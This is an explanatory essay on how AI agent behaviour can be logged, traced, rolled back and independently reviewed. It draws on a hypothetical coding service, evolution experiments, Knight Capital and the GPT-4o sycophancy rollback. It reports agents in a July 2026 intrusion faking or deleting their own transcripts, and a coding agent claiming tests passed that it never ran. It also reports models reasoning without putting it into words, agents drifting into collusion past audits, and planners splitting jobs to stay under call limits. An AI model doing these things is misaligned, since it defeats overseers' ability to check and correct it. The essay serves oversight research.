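A company that controls the whole log could still change an entry and hide the change by recomputing all the hashes. To rule that out, it can send the latest hash to an outsider every hour. The outsider learns nothing about the contents, but can later detect a change to anything logged before the last hash arrived. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch forged website certificates. Those logs arrange their hashes in a tree, so proving that one entry is among a billion takes only about 30 hashes.

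A hash shows only that nobody has changed an entry since it went into the log, not that the entry was true. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion researched ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside investigators found successful small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and couldn't rule out that they had missed better attempts. A safer log would come from a program the agent can't alter, such as the gateway that carries its tool calls. If a planner's transcript contains three calls and the gateway's log contains five, the engineers can tell that the transcript is missing two.

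A provenance record links versions to each other. For a tool in the registry, it might hold the hash of the file, the hashes of the tools it came from, who or what edited it, the request that prompted the edit, and the test results. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, records part of this automatically, because each version's identifier is a hash computed partly from its parent's identifier. A company with good provenance records can list every known descendant of a faulty tool within seconds.

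### Replaying evolution from the freezer

A record is much more useful when somebody can restart the process from it. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* explains that microbes survive freezing, so biologists can keep a frozen sample as a record of a population and later restart its evolution from that sample. Lenski's laboratory freezes samples of its twelve *E. coli* populations every 500 generations.

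The population that evolved the ability to feed on citrate had done so by about generation 31,500. In a 2008 paper, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations. The cause might have been a single extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or a fairly ordinary mutation that worked only because of earlier mutations. The surviving bacteria would look the same under either explanation, but the results of a replay should differ. If the mutation was simply rare, bacteria from early samples should be as likely to evolve the ability as bacteria from late ones.

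No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations produced them significantly more often. Blount and colleagues concluded that some preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone could see its effect. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to use citrate after 30 years.

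Replays can also overturn an obvious explanation. In the same population, bacteria that couldn't use citrate lived alongside those that could for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that better-adapted citrate users had driven them out. They restarted the population from two points before the extinction, 20 times each, and ran every copy for 500 generations. The bacteria that couldn't use citrate survived in all 40 replays. They could also reinvade the population that had lost them. Turner and colleagues inferred that an unnoticed disturbance in the laboratory had caused the extinction, and frozen samples don't record such disturbances.

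These experiments are slow, since 500 generations take about 75 days. An engineer can restore a saved agent in minutes, change one sentence of its instructions and run it a thousand times.

### Finding one version among 1,024

Suppose the coding service has saved 1,024 successive versions of its planner since a version that behaved well, and the latest one makes surplus calls. Testing them in order might take 1,024 tests. The engineers can instead test version 512 first. If it makes surplus calls, the behaviour began in versions 1 to 512, and if it doesn't, in versions 513 to 1,024. Each test halves the number of versions that could have introduced the behaviour, so ten tests leave one. At an hour per test, the search takes ten hours instead of up to about six weeks, and a million versions would need only about 20 tests. Git has a built-in command for this kind of search.

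The method assumes that each test gives a clear answer, but tests of language models often don't. Suppose faulty planners make surplus calls on one job in five and sound planners never do. A faulty planner then passes a one-job test 80% of the time. Giving each version 31 jobs cuts that chance to 0.8³¹, or about 0.1%, but the search then takes 310 jobs instead of 10. If sound planners also make a surplus call now and then, the engineers have to detect a difference between two rates, which can take thousands of jobs per version. One wrong result also sends the rest of the search into the wrong half, so a search of ten tests that are each 90% reliable finds the right version only about 35% of the time.

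The search can also miss a cause when changes interact. Perhaps version 300 let planners save notes, version 700 let them read each other's notes, and the scheme needs both. The search will stop at version 700, although removing the earlier change would also end the scheme. Geneticists call such dependence between mutations epistasis, and *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains how it makes later evolution depend on earlier steps. Engineers can test two suspect changes in all four combinations, but 20 suspects have more than a million combinations. If a behaviour comes and goes, the search finds one of its starting points and gives no sign that there were others.

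The surroundings may have changed too. An engineer who runs version 300 today runs it with today's tools and websites, and possibly with a different language model behind the same name. If the surplus calls came from a change in the registry, every version of the planner might now make them, and the engineer would wrongly trace them to version 1. The company can store the replies that each tool gave at the time and feed them back during a replay. But if the replayed planner sends a request that the original didn't, there is no stored reply. The company also can't restore customers or other companies' agents from a file.

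Outsiders could not restart the agent involved in the July intrusion. Henry reports that OpenAI told the investigators the research model behind most of the activity was no longer available to query, even for OpenAI's own researchers.

### Acts without reasons

A complete log of tool calls would show that a planner made five calls when three would have been enough, but not whether the planner was checking its work, had misread an instruction or was trying to keep a tool in use. Engineers would want to respond differently in each case.

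The volume of records also makes them hard to review. One person would need about 29 working weeks to spend one minute on each of the July agents' 70,000 messages and files, but the investigators had six days on site.

An auditor who reads each log separately may still miss the cause. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) warn that agents that each pass an audit can drift into collusion as they interact. They propose explicit rules for what overseers can observe and how they record and review evidence. In the coding service, ten tools might each add one defensible call to a job. An auditor would see that the total was excessive only by following whole jobs across tools, which requires every tool's log to carry the same job number.

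Agents' own reports fill some gaps in the records, but they need checking. One coding agent, for example, wrote that its tests had passed when it had not run any.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Officials' minutes are perhaps the nearest human equivalent, although a model usually writes its reasoning before acting and at much greater length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that this method misses some cases and may not keep working.

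There is fairly good evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps with monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions helped further. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate afterwards, and *Do AI models want to be monitored* confirms that the monitor was not running on those evaluations.

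However, a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, used hints that it usually didn't mention. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

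Developers have some control over this. *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests replacing a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model can be as capable and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects technical and commercial pressures to push the other way in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Companies have a financial motive to shorten the reasoning because they pay for every word of it.

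### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. This could in principle supply evidence that does not appear in the model's written output.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, and Lindsey describes a shift towards work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Translating activations into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

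*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translators. It has two parts, each starting as a copy of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry much of the information in the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward truthful or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

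Researchers can also alter activations and see what changes, which is a stronger test than reading them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful actions in 100 scenarios designed to elicit them, but in over 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test. Henry reports that Anthropic then suppressed the activity that seemed to carry this suspicion. With some versions of the intervention, the rate of harmful actions rose to 8 or 9%, while random changes of the same kind had no such effect. The suspicion therefore partly explained the good score. Even with the suspicion suppressed, the model did no worse than its predecessor, which had a rate of about 11%.

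Such methods complement the search through versions. Suppose engineers have used ten tests to find the planner update that introduced surplus calls. If that update changed the model, they can compare the model's internals before and after it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe using this comparison to study why a bad round of fine-tuning made a model misbehave. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing individual neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models.

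The volume problem is worse here. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of active features, the patterns that researchers try to interpret. Averaging over a whole turn of conversation reduces the number and makes the result easier to read, but it loses details that an investigator might need. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time, but could use them to pick the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the detailed ones.

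### AI as auditor

An AI auditor can read logs that no human team could get through, as in the July investigation, and a company could run one continuously. The hard part is then checking what the auditor finds. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. At an hour each, reviewing the other 21,119 would take one person more than ten years of full-time work.

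A high confirmation rate also doesn't show how many flaws the auditor missed, and an auditor that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same flaws they do.

Outside auditors can use only the records a company lets them see, however complete those records are. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), produced for the testing organisation METR, examines part of Anthropic's safety case and is based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

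### What a proof covers

People can answer some questions about software without having to trust the auditor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can try only a sample of the possible inputs, because even a 100-byte file has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible contents.

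The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program will finish normally on every input below a certain size. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement in the language of Rocq, a proof checker whose small core verifies each step. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title. Nobody has to read those lines, because the checker would reject a wrong step however persuasive it looked. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, while this project took a few weeks.

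EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and single-threaded programs in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the programs can't crash, misuse memory or fail their built-in checks, but they could still return wrong answers. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies to the patched program and not to older copies that people are still running.

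People also have to check that the proof is about the right thing. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing the definitions and theorem statements for human review was the main bottleneck, because Claude's versions were hard to read. A fault can also lie in a part that the proof assumes is correct. Symbolic Software (2026) describes how a bug in a low-level layer of libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library, made it produce wrong outputs. A week later, Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), written for the firm behind the library, said that developers should state exactly what they verify, against which specification and on what assumptions.

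The coding service could prove that its gateway never allows more than three calls per job. Planners that split each repair into two jobs would stay within that limit and still make six calls per repair. The company could prove a limit per customer instead, but it would first have to notice the splitting. Nobody knows how to write a precise specification for "makes only the calls that a good repair needs", so the company can't prove anything comparable about the planner itself.

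### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing as high-risk. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 12 does not require hashes or a record of the system's reasoning.

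The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents.

An automated programmer like the coding service would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, so its logging rules would probably not have applied to the OpenAI agents behind the Medicare breach or the July intrusion.

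## Can a bad change be undone?

Suppose the coding service's engineers have found the planner update that introduced the surplus calls. They can restore the old planner only if they kept everything it needs to run. Even then, the new planner may have done things that restoring the old one won't reverse.

### Pinning, staging and rolling back

Version pinning means asking for one exact version of a component instead of whichever is newest. A developer who requests the model "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" gets that snapshot, and later changes to GPT-4o don't affect the developer's product. To pin a whole system, the service would also have to pin its prompts, tools and settings, since a change in any of them can alter what the planner does.

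A pinned version works only as long as somebody keeps running it. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that this snapshot would stop working on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice. The company's stated minimum for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. A company that has its own copy of a model's weights can keep using the model as long as it likes.

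In a staged release, engineers send a small share of the traffic, perhaps 1%, to the new version and compare its results with the old version's. They raise the share to 10%, 50% and finally 100% only if nothing looks wrong. This limits how many people a fault reaches, but a small stage can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in one job in 10,000 and the first stage handles 5,000 jobs, there is a 61% chance that the fault won't appear in that stage.

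If something does go wrong, a rollback usually goes like this:

1. Engineers stop all other releases, so that nothing else changes while they work.
2. They send new requests to the old version, which they have kept ready with its prompts, tools and settings.
3. They deal with unfinished jobs, and with any data from the new version that the old one can't read.
4. They check that the fault has gone, and make sure the next update doesn't bring it back.

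Switching the traffic may take seconds. Leftover jobs and data tend to cause more trouble.

### Species and government offices

Evolution stores no earlier versions, so once a new variant has displaced an old one, the old genome is lost unless somebody froze a sample, as Lenski's laboratory does. Mutations can reverse earlier mutations, but by then other parts of the organism may depend on the change. In 2009 Jamie Bridgham, Eric Ortlund and Joseph Thornton studied a hormone receptor that had changed its function more than 400 million years ago. They reconstructed the newer form and reversed the mutations that had given it its new function. The protein stopped working, because five later mutations had destabilised parts that the old form needed. They had to reverse those five as well to restore the old function.

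Bureaucracies keep their old rules, and a legislature can reinstate one word for word, but it can't bring back the people who knew how to apply it. In 2019 and 2020 the US Interior Department moved most headquarters jobs at its Bureau of Land Management from Washington to western states. Of the 328 employees affected, 287 retired or found other work. In 2021 a new administration decided to move the headquarters back, but the bureau still had to replace most of the staff and their knowledge of the job.

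A stored AI component's weights are the same after a year on a disk, and engineers can restore all of its parts together, including the ones that depend on each other.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is the clearest case of selection on approval followed by a rollback. The company published two accounts of it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

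The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, and training then makes such answers more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

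Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but their combined effect could still be harmful. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4. The answer still loses 0.6 points with any one change but gains 0.2 with all three, so training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite some expert testers' unease, partly because of a trial with a small group of users. That trial measured much the same approval that training had just rewarded, so it was poorly suited to finding answers that pleased people too much. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

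The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback was complete about five days after the release began. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

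The rollback was fast, and it worked largely because OpenAI ran every copy of the model and still had the old version. No user had to install anything or agree to the change. But the rollback couldn't undo what the model had already told people, which by OpenAI's own account included fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI also had to separately change the process that had produced the update. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good.

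### Knight Capital's attempted reversal

When software at the broker Knight Capital ran out of control on 1 August 2012, the firm made the problem worse by going back to an older version. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

Knight's order router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the code Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and didn't check whether the function still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched on Power Peg.

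Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. Staging the installation did little to help, because the orders that would have exposed the mistake didn't arrive until the programme began. On the morning of 1 August an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff generally didn't read such messages, and nobody acted on these before trading started.

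On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

While the orders were still going out, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg, and the incoming orders still carried the flag, so all eight servers now had the fault. The old software had been harmless only while nobody sent it flagged orders. Knight had restored the old code but not the old inputs, and nobody had tested that combination.

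Disconnecting the router would have been safer than repairing it live, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The firm later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

The coding service could make the same mistake. An old planner might misread the output of tools that have changed since it was last used, or rely on a check that engineers have removed. The company could guard against this by regularly running the stored planner on current jobs.

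### Out of reach

Rollback doesn't reach effects outside the system. Knight could reinstall its software, but that didn't reverse its trades. Exchanges can cancel trades, as they did after the Flash Crash, but only because they have authority over both sides of a trade. Deleted data can be just as hard to recover. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to preserve six deliberately damaged test files but accidentally overwrote them with working ones. It later made new files that were damaged enough to pass as bad input, but their contents didn't match the originals.

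Developers also cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published its WizardLM-2 language models and withdrew them about a day later, because it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the weights, and some had posted them elsewhere.

Deleting the original copy of a model may not take the model out of use, because copies that other people host can replace it completely. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Programs that fetched the model from that page failed until their developers pointed them to somebody else's copy.

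Memories can survive a change of model. In July 2026, agents running on a different OpenAI model used material from the earlier group of agents to get back into the company's systems. *ChronoMem* (2026) presents a partial remedy that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole long-term memory at every change, so a user can ask to restore an earlier one. It doesn't undo the agent's effects on other systems, including notes that other agents have already read.

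Tools built on a version stop working when that version is withdrawn. OpenAI's shutdown dates apply both to its base models and to the fine-tuned models customers have made from them. If the coding service had fine-tuned a planner from a faulty base model, it would lose the planner when the base model was shut down, including anything the planner did well. As more customers build on a bad version, more of them have a reason to oppose its withdrawal.

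### Users who want the old version back

OpenAI met this kind of opposition in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period (Willison, 2025). Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users were mourning models that had served them as friends or therapists. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

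OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after the company had restored it. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that was still a lot of people because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that newer models now offered more of that warmth.

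*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who built imitations of the model. Others were still campaigning to save it in October. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers a proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods. OpenAI has since set January 2027 as the date when developers will lose access to the remaining dated versions of the main model.

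OpenAI could fully withdraw GPT-4o because it had never released the weights. If it had accepted the archive proposal, GPT-4o would have been impossible to withdraw, like WizardLM-2.

The trait that users defended resembles the one that the April update had exaggerated. A developer that selects models for user approval may therefore also select for models that are hard to withdraw. This can happen without the model planning or even representing it, because it is the users who resist the withdrawal.

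### Undo for agents

Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Researchers have therefore begun to build undo into the systems that carry out agents' actions, though such work is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory and state in agents, found that only 27 of 435 works included any rollback mechanism, and even fewer included a way to undo a payment or a deletion.

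An operator can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but the agent's changes to the world are only partly reversible (*Revisable by Design*, 2026). In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried to find out how much of that change can be reversed. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that offer tools to AI agents, and 203 of the tools changed something.

| Label | Meaning | Tools | Share of those that change something |
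|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | 15% |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | 18 | 9% |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 19% |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | 115 | 57% |

These labels are draft judgements. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft. Sufi put 67 of the other tools in a less reversible class and six in a more reversible one.

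Even a reversible change can be awkward to undo after someone else has built on it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file to its state before the agent's edit erased a colleague's later work every time. A program that merged the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's if they were in different paragraphs. If the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In Git, a standard command for undoing the last change removed a colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place.

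Zhuang and colleagues tested a system that saves an agent's context and working files at every decision. An agent that gets stuck can undo its changes by returning to an earlier point, and it keeps a short note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, the system raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly, agents that could rewind recovered 30% of the time, compared with 8% for agents that just kept trying.

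When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's context but not its files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no undo at all. At Knight, too, restoring only part of the system was worse than restoring none of it. The full system restores both context and files, but the only files it covers are those in the agent's working folder, and it can't take back a network request. The agent also learned from hidden checks whenever its work was still wrong, an advantage that real projects often lack.

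Another approach is to delay an agent's actions until a person or a program has checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task ends, the system checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all. It checks them together because steps that look routine individually can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent might leak a password by reading a log that contains it, summarising the log and posting the summary in a company chat.

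Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks of their own design. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, and in separate tests a typical rollback took about four milliseconds. Tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon, but this figure excludes the time people spent approving actions.

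Approvals are probably the larger burden. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the rules would have required permission 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would face nearly 16,000 requests, which would take about 130 hours a day to answer at 30 seconds each. The rules would have paused the harmful action in all 29 of the recorded attacks where the researchers could identify one. A simpler rule that requires permission before any change would have paused 18, with almost as many requests. The difference came entirely from treating web browsing as a possible way for data to leak.

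Some systems compensate for an action with another one, such as a refund for a payment, instead of restoring the old state. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems, SagaLLM and STRATUS. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of what the agent has done, and a separate undo agent reverses the latest batch of actions if they made the system worse. Compensation can be incomplete. For example, a refund returns the money but doesn't make up for the time the customer couldn't use it.

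### One owner, and enough time

The ability to roll back a bad change gives people more control over AI than they have over species or government offices, but only if one party still holds all the copies and someone notices the harm before it becomes irreversible. OpenAI held all the copies of GPT-4o, and users noticed the model's flattery within days.

Control weakens quickly as the number of owners grows. If 50 companies hold copies of a faulty component, and each independently has a 98% chance of withdrawing it, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. Where components can spread without anyone's permission, one remaining copy may be enough for the faulty one to spread again. Customers also have a good reason to want their own copies, which let them keep using a good version after the supplier's shutdown date, but those copies also prevent the supplier from withdrawing a bad version.

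The time available for a rollback depends on how often the component does something irreversible. Suppose a service runs 100 million jobs a day and the component does something irreversible in one job in a million. If the company needs four days to begin a rollback, as OpenAI did, there will be 400 irreversible cases by then. Restoring the old version will prevent more of them but won't undo those that have already happened.

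Delaying a commitment can leave time to cancel it. If the coding service held every payment to tool makers for a day, it could cancel the charges for any surplus calls it noticed that day. But the hold has to last longer than it takes to notice the fault, and customers and suppliers won't wait for weeks. A one-day hold would not have helped with a fault that took weeks to find, as the Medicare breach did.

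## Do checks borrowed from institutions work for copies?

Somebody has to notice a harmful change before a company can undo it. Human institutions are fairly good at catching mistakes and misconduct, even though none of their members is fully reliable. Courts let the losing side appeal to different judges. Outside auditors check a company's accounts, and scientific journals send papers to researchers who had no part in the work. Many constitutions divide power between a legislature, an executive and courts so that each can block the others. AI agents could fill all these roles, but these checks rely on facts about people that may not be true of agents.

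Human reviewers make partly different mistakes, so a second reviewer catches some of what the first missed. People also remain identifiable over time, so an auditor who approves false accounts risks losing future clients. Most people will go to some trouble to avoid fines, dismissal or prison. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 over false accounts, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had about 85,000 employees. Within a year, Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

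Copying, speed and replaceable identity affect each of these conditions, though not always for the worse.

| What the check needs | Copying | Speed | Replaceable identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly independent mistakes | Copies tend to miss the same faults | Reviewers can read each other's verdicts in seconds and settle on an early mistake | One operator can pose as many reviewers |
| Lasting reputations | A version's test record applies to all its exact copies | An agent can build a good record in days, then exploit it | An agent with a bad record can return under a new name |
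| Sanctions that hurt | Deleting one copy costs the others nothing | A slow penalty comes many cycles late, but an automatic one can come at once | The offender may be gone before the penalty arrives |

### How many reviewers is a panel worth?

Suppose nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

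Most panels fall somewhere in between. Score each reviewer 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and let *r* be the correlation between any two reviewers' scores. If each score has variance *σ*², the average of *n* scores has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent scores has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

the effective number of reviewers, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. With *r* at 0.5, 100 reviewers are worth 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. With *r* at 0.1, the same 100 would be worth about nine. Exact copies that get the same input and produce the same output have an *r* of 1, so any number of them is worth one.

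Different models also share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

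Shared mistakes also make second opinions less useful. A job applicant wrongly rejected by one firm can normally try another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

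A model that judges another model's work may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark written answers by other models. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

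*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on questions about what follows from short texts. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Across three datasets, the panel was equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. When all nine models agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Choosing one model from each family didn't help, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

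Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same questions, so people share mistakes too. The comparison probably favors people, because human opinion also defined the correct answers.

Newer models look worse in this respect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

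| Panel | Members | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Human annotators on the same questions | 10 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 4.0 to 5.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues' open-weight judges (five models, two prompts each) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

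The last panel does best among the models because strong and weak models make different mistakes. The average correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was 0.07. This independence didn't always make the panel more accurate. On that benchmark, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second benchmark, about safety, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% against 68.0%.

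A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when a few judges shared a weakness, the measured correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable. Someone who wants to get a bad tool past a panel needs to find only one weakness that enough of the judges share.

Checking different evidence may help more than adding votes. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that flags approvals where a panel's members probably missed the same factual error, and has them checked against sources. In the coding service, a simple program that counts calls would be a better second reviewer than another copy of the first, because it isn't prone to missing the same errors as the model.

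### Names and penalties

Suppose a tool developer expects to earn $2,000 from future jobs and could gain $500 by adding unnecessary calls. Losing their reputation would cost the developer four times what they would gain by cheating. But if they can open a new account that earns just as much straight away, being caught costs nothing. The economist Eric Friedman and the computer scientist Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that communities where people can easily change names tend to make newcomers earn trust first, which also penalises honest newcomers.

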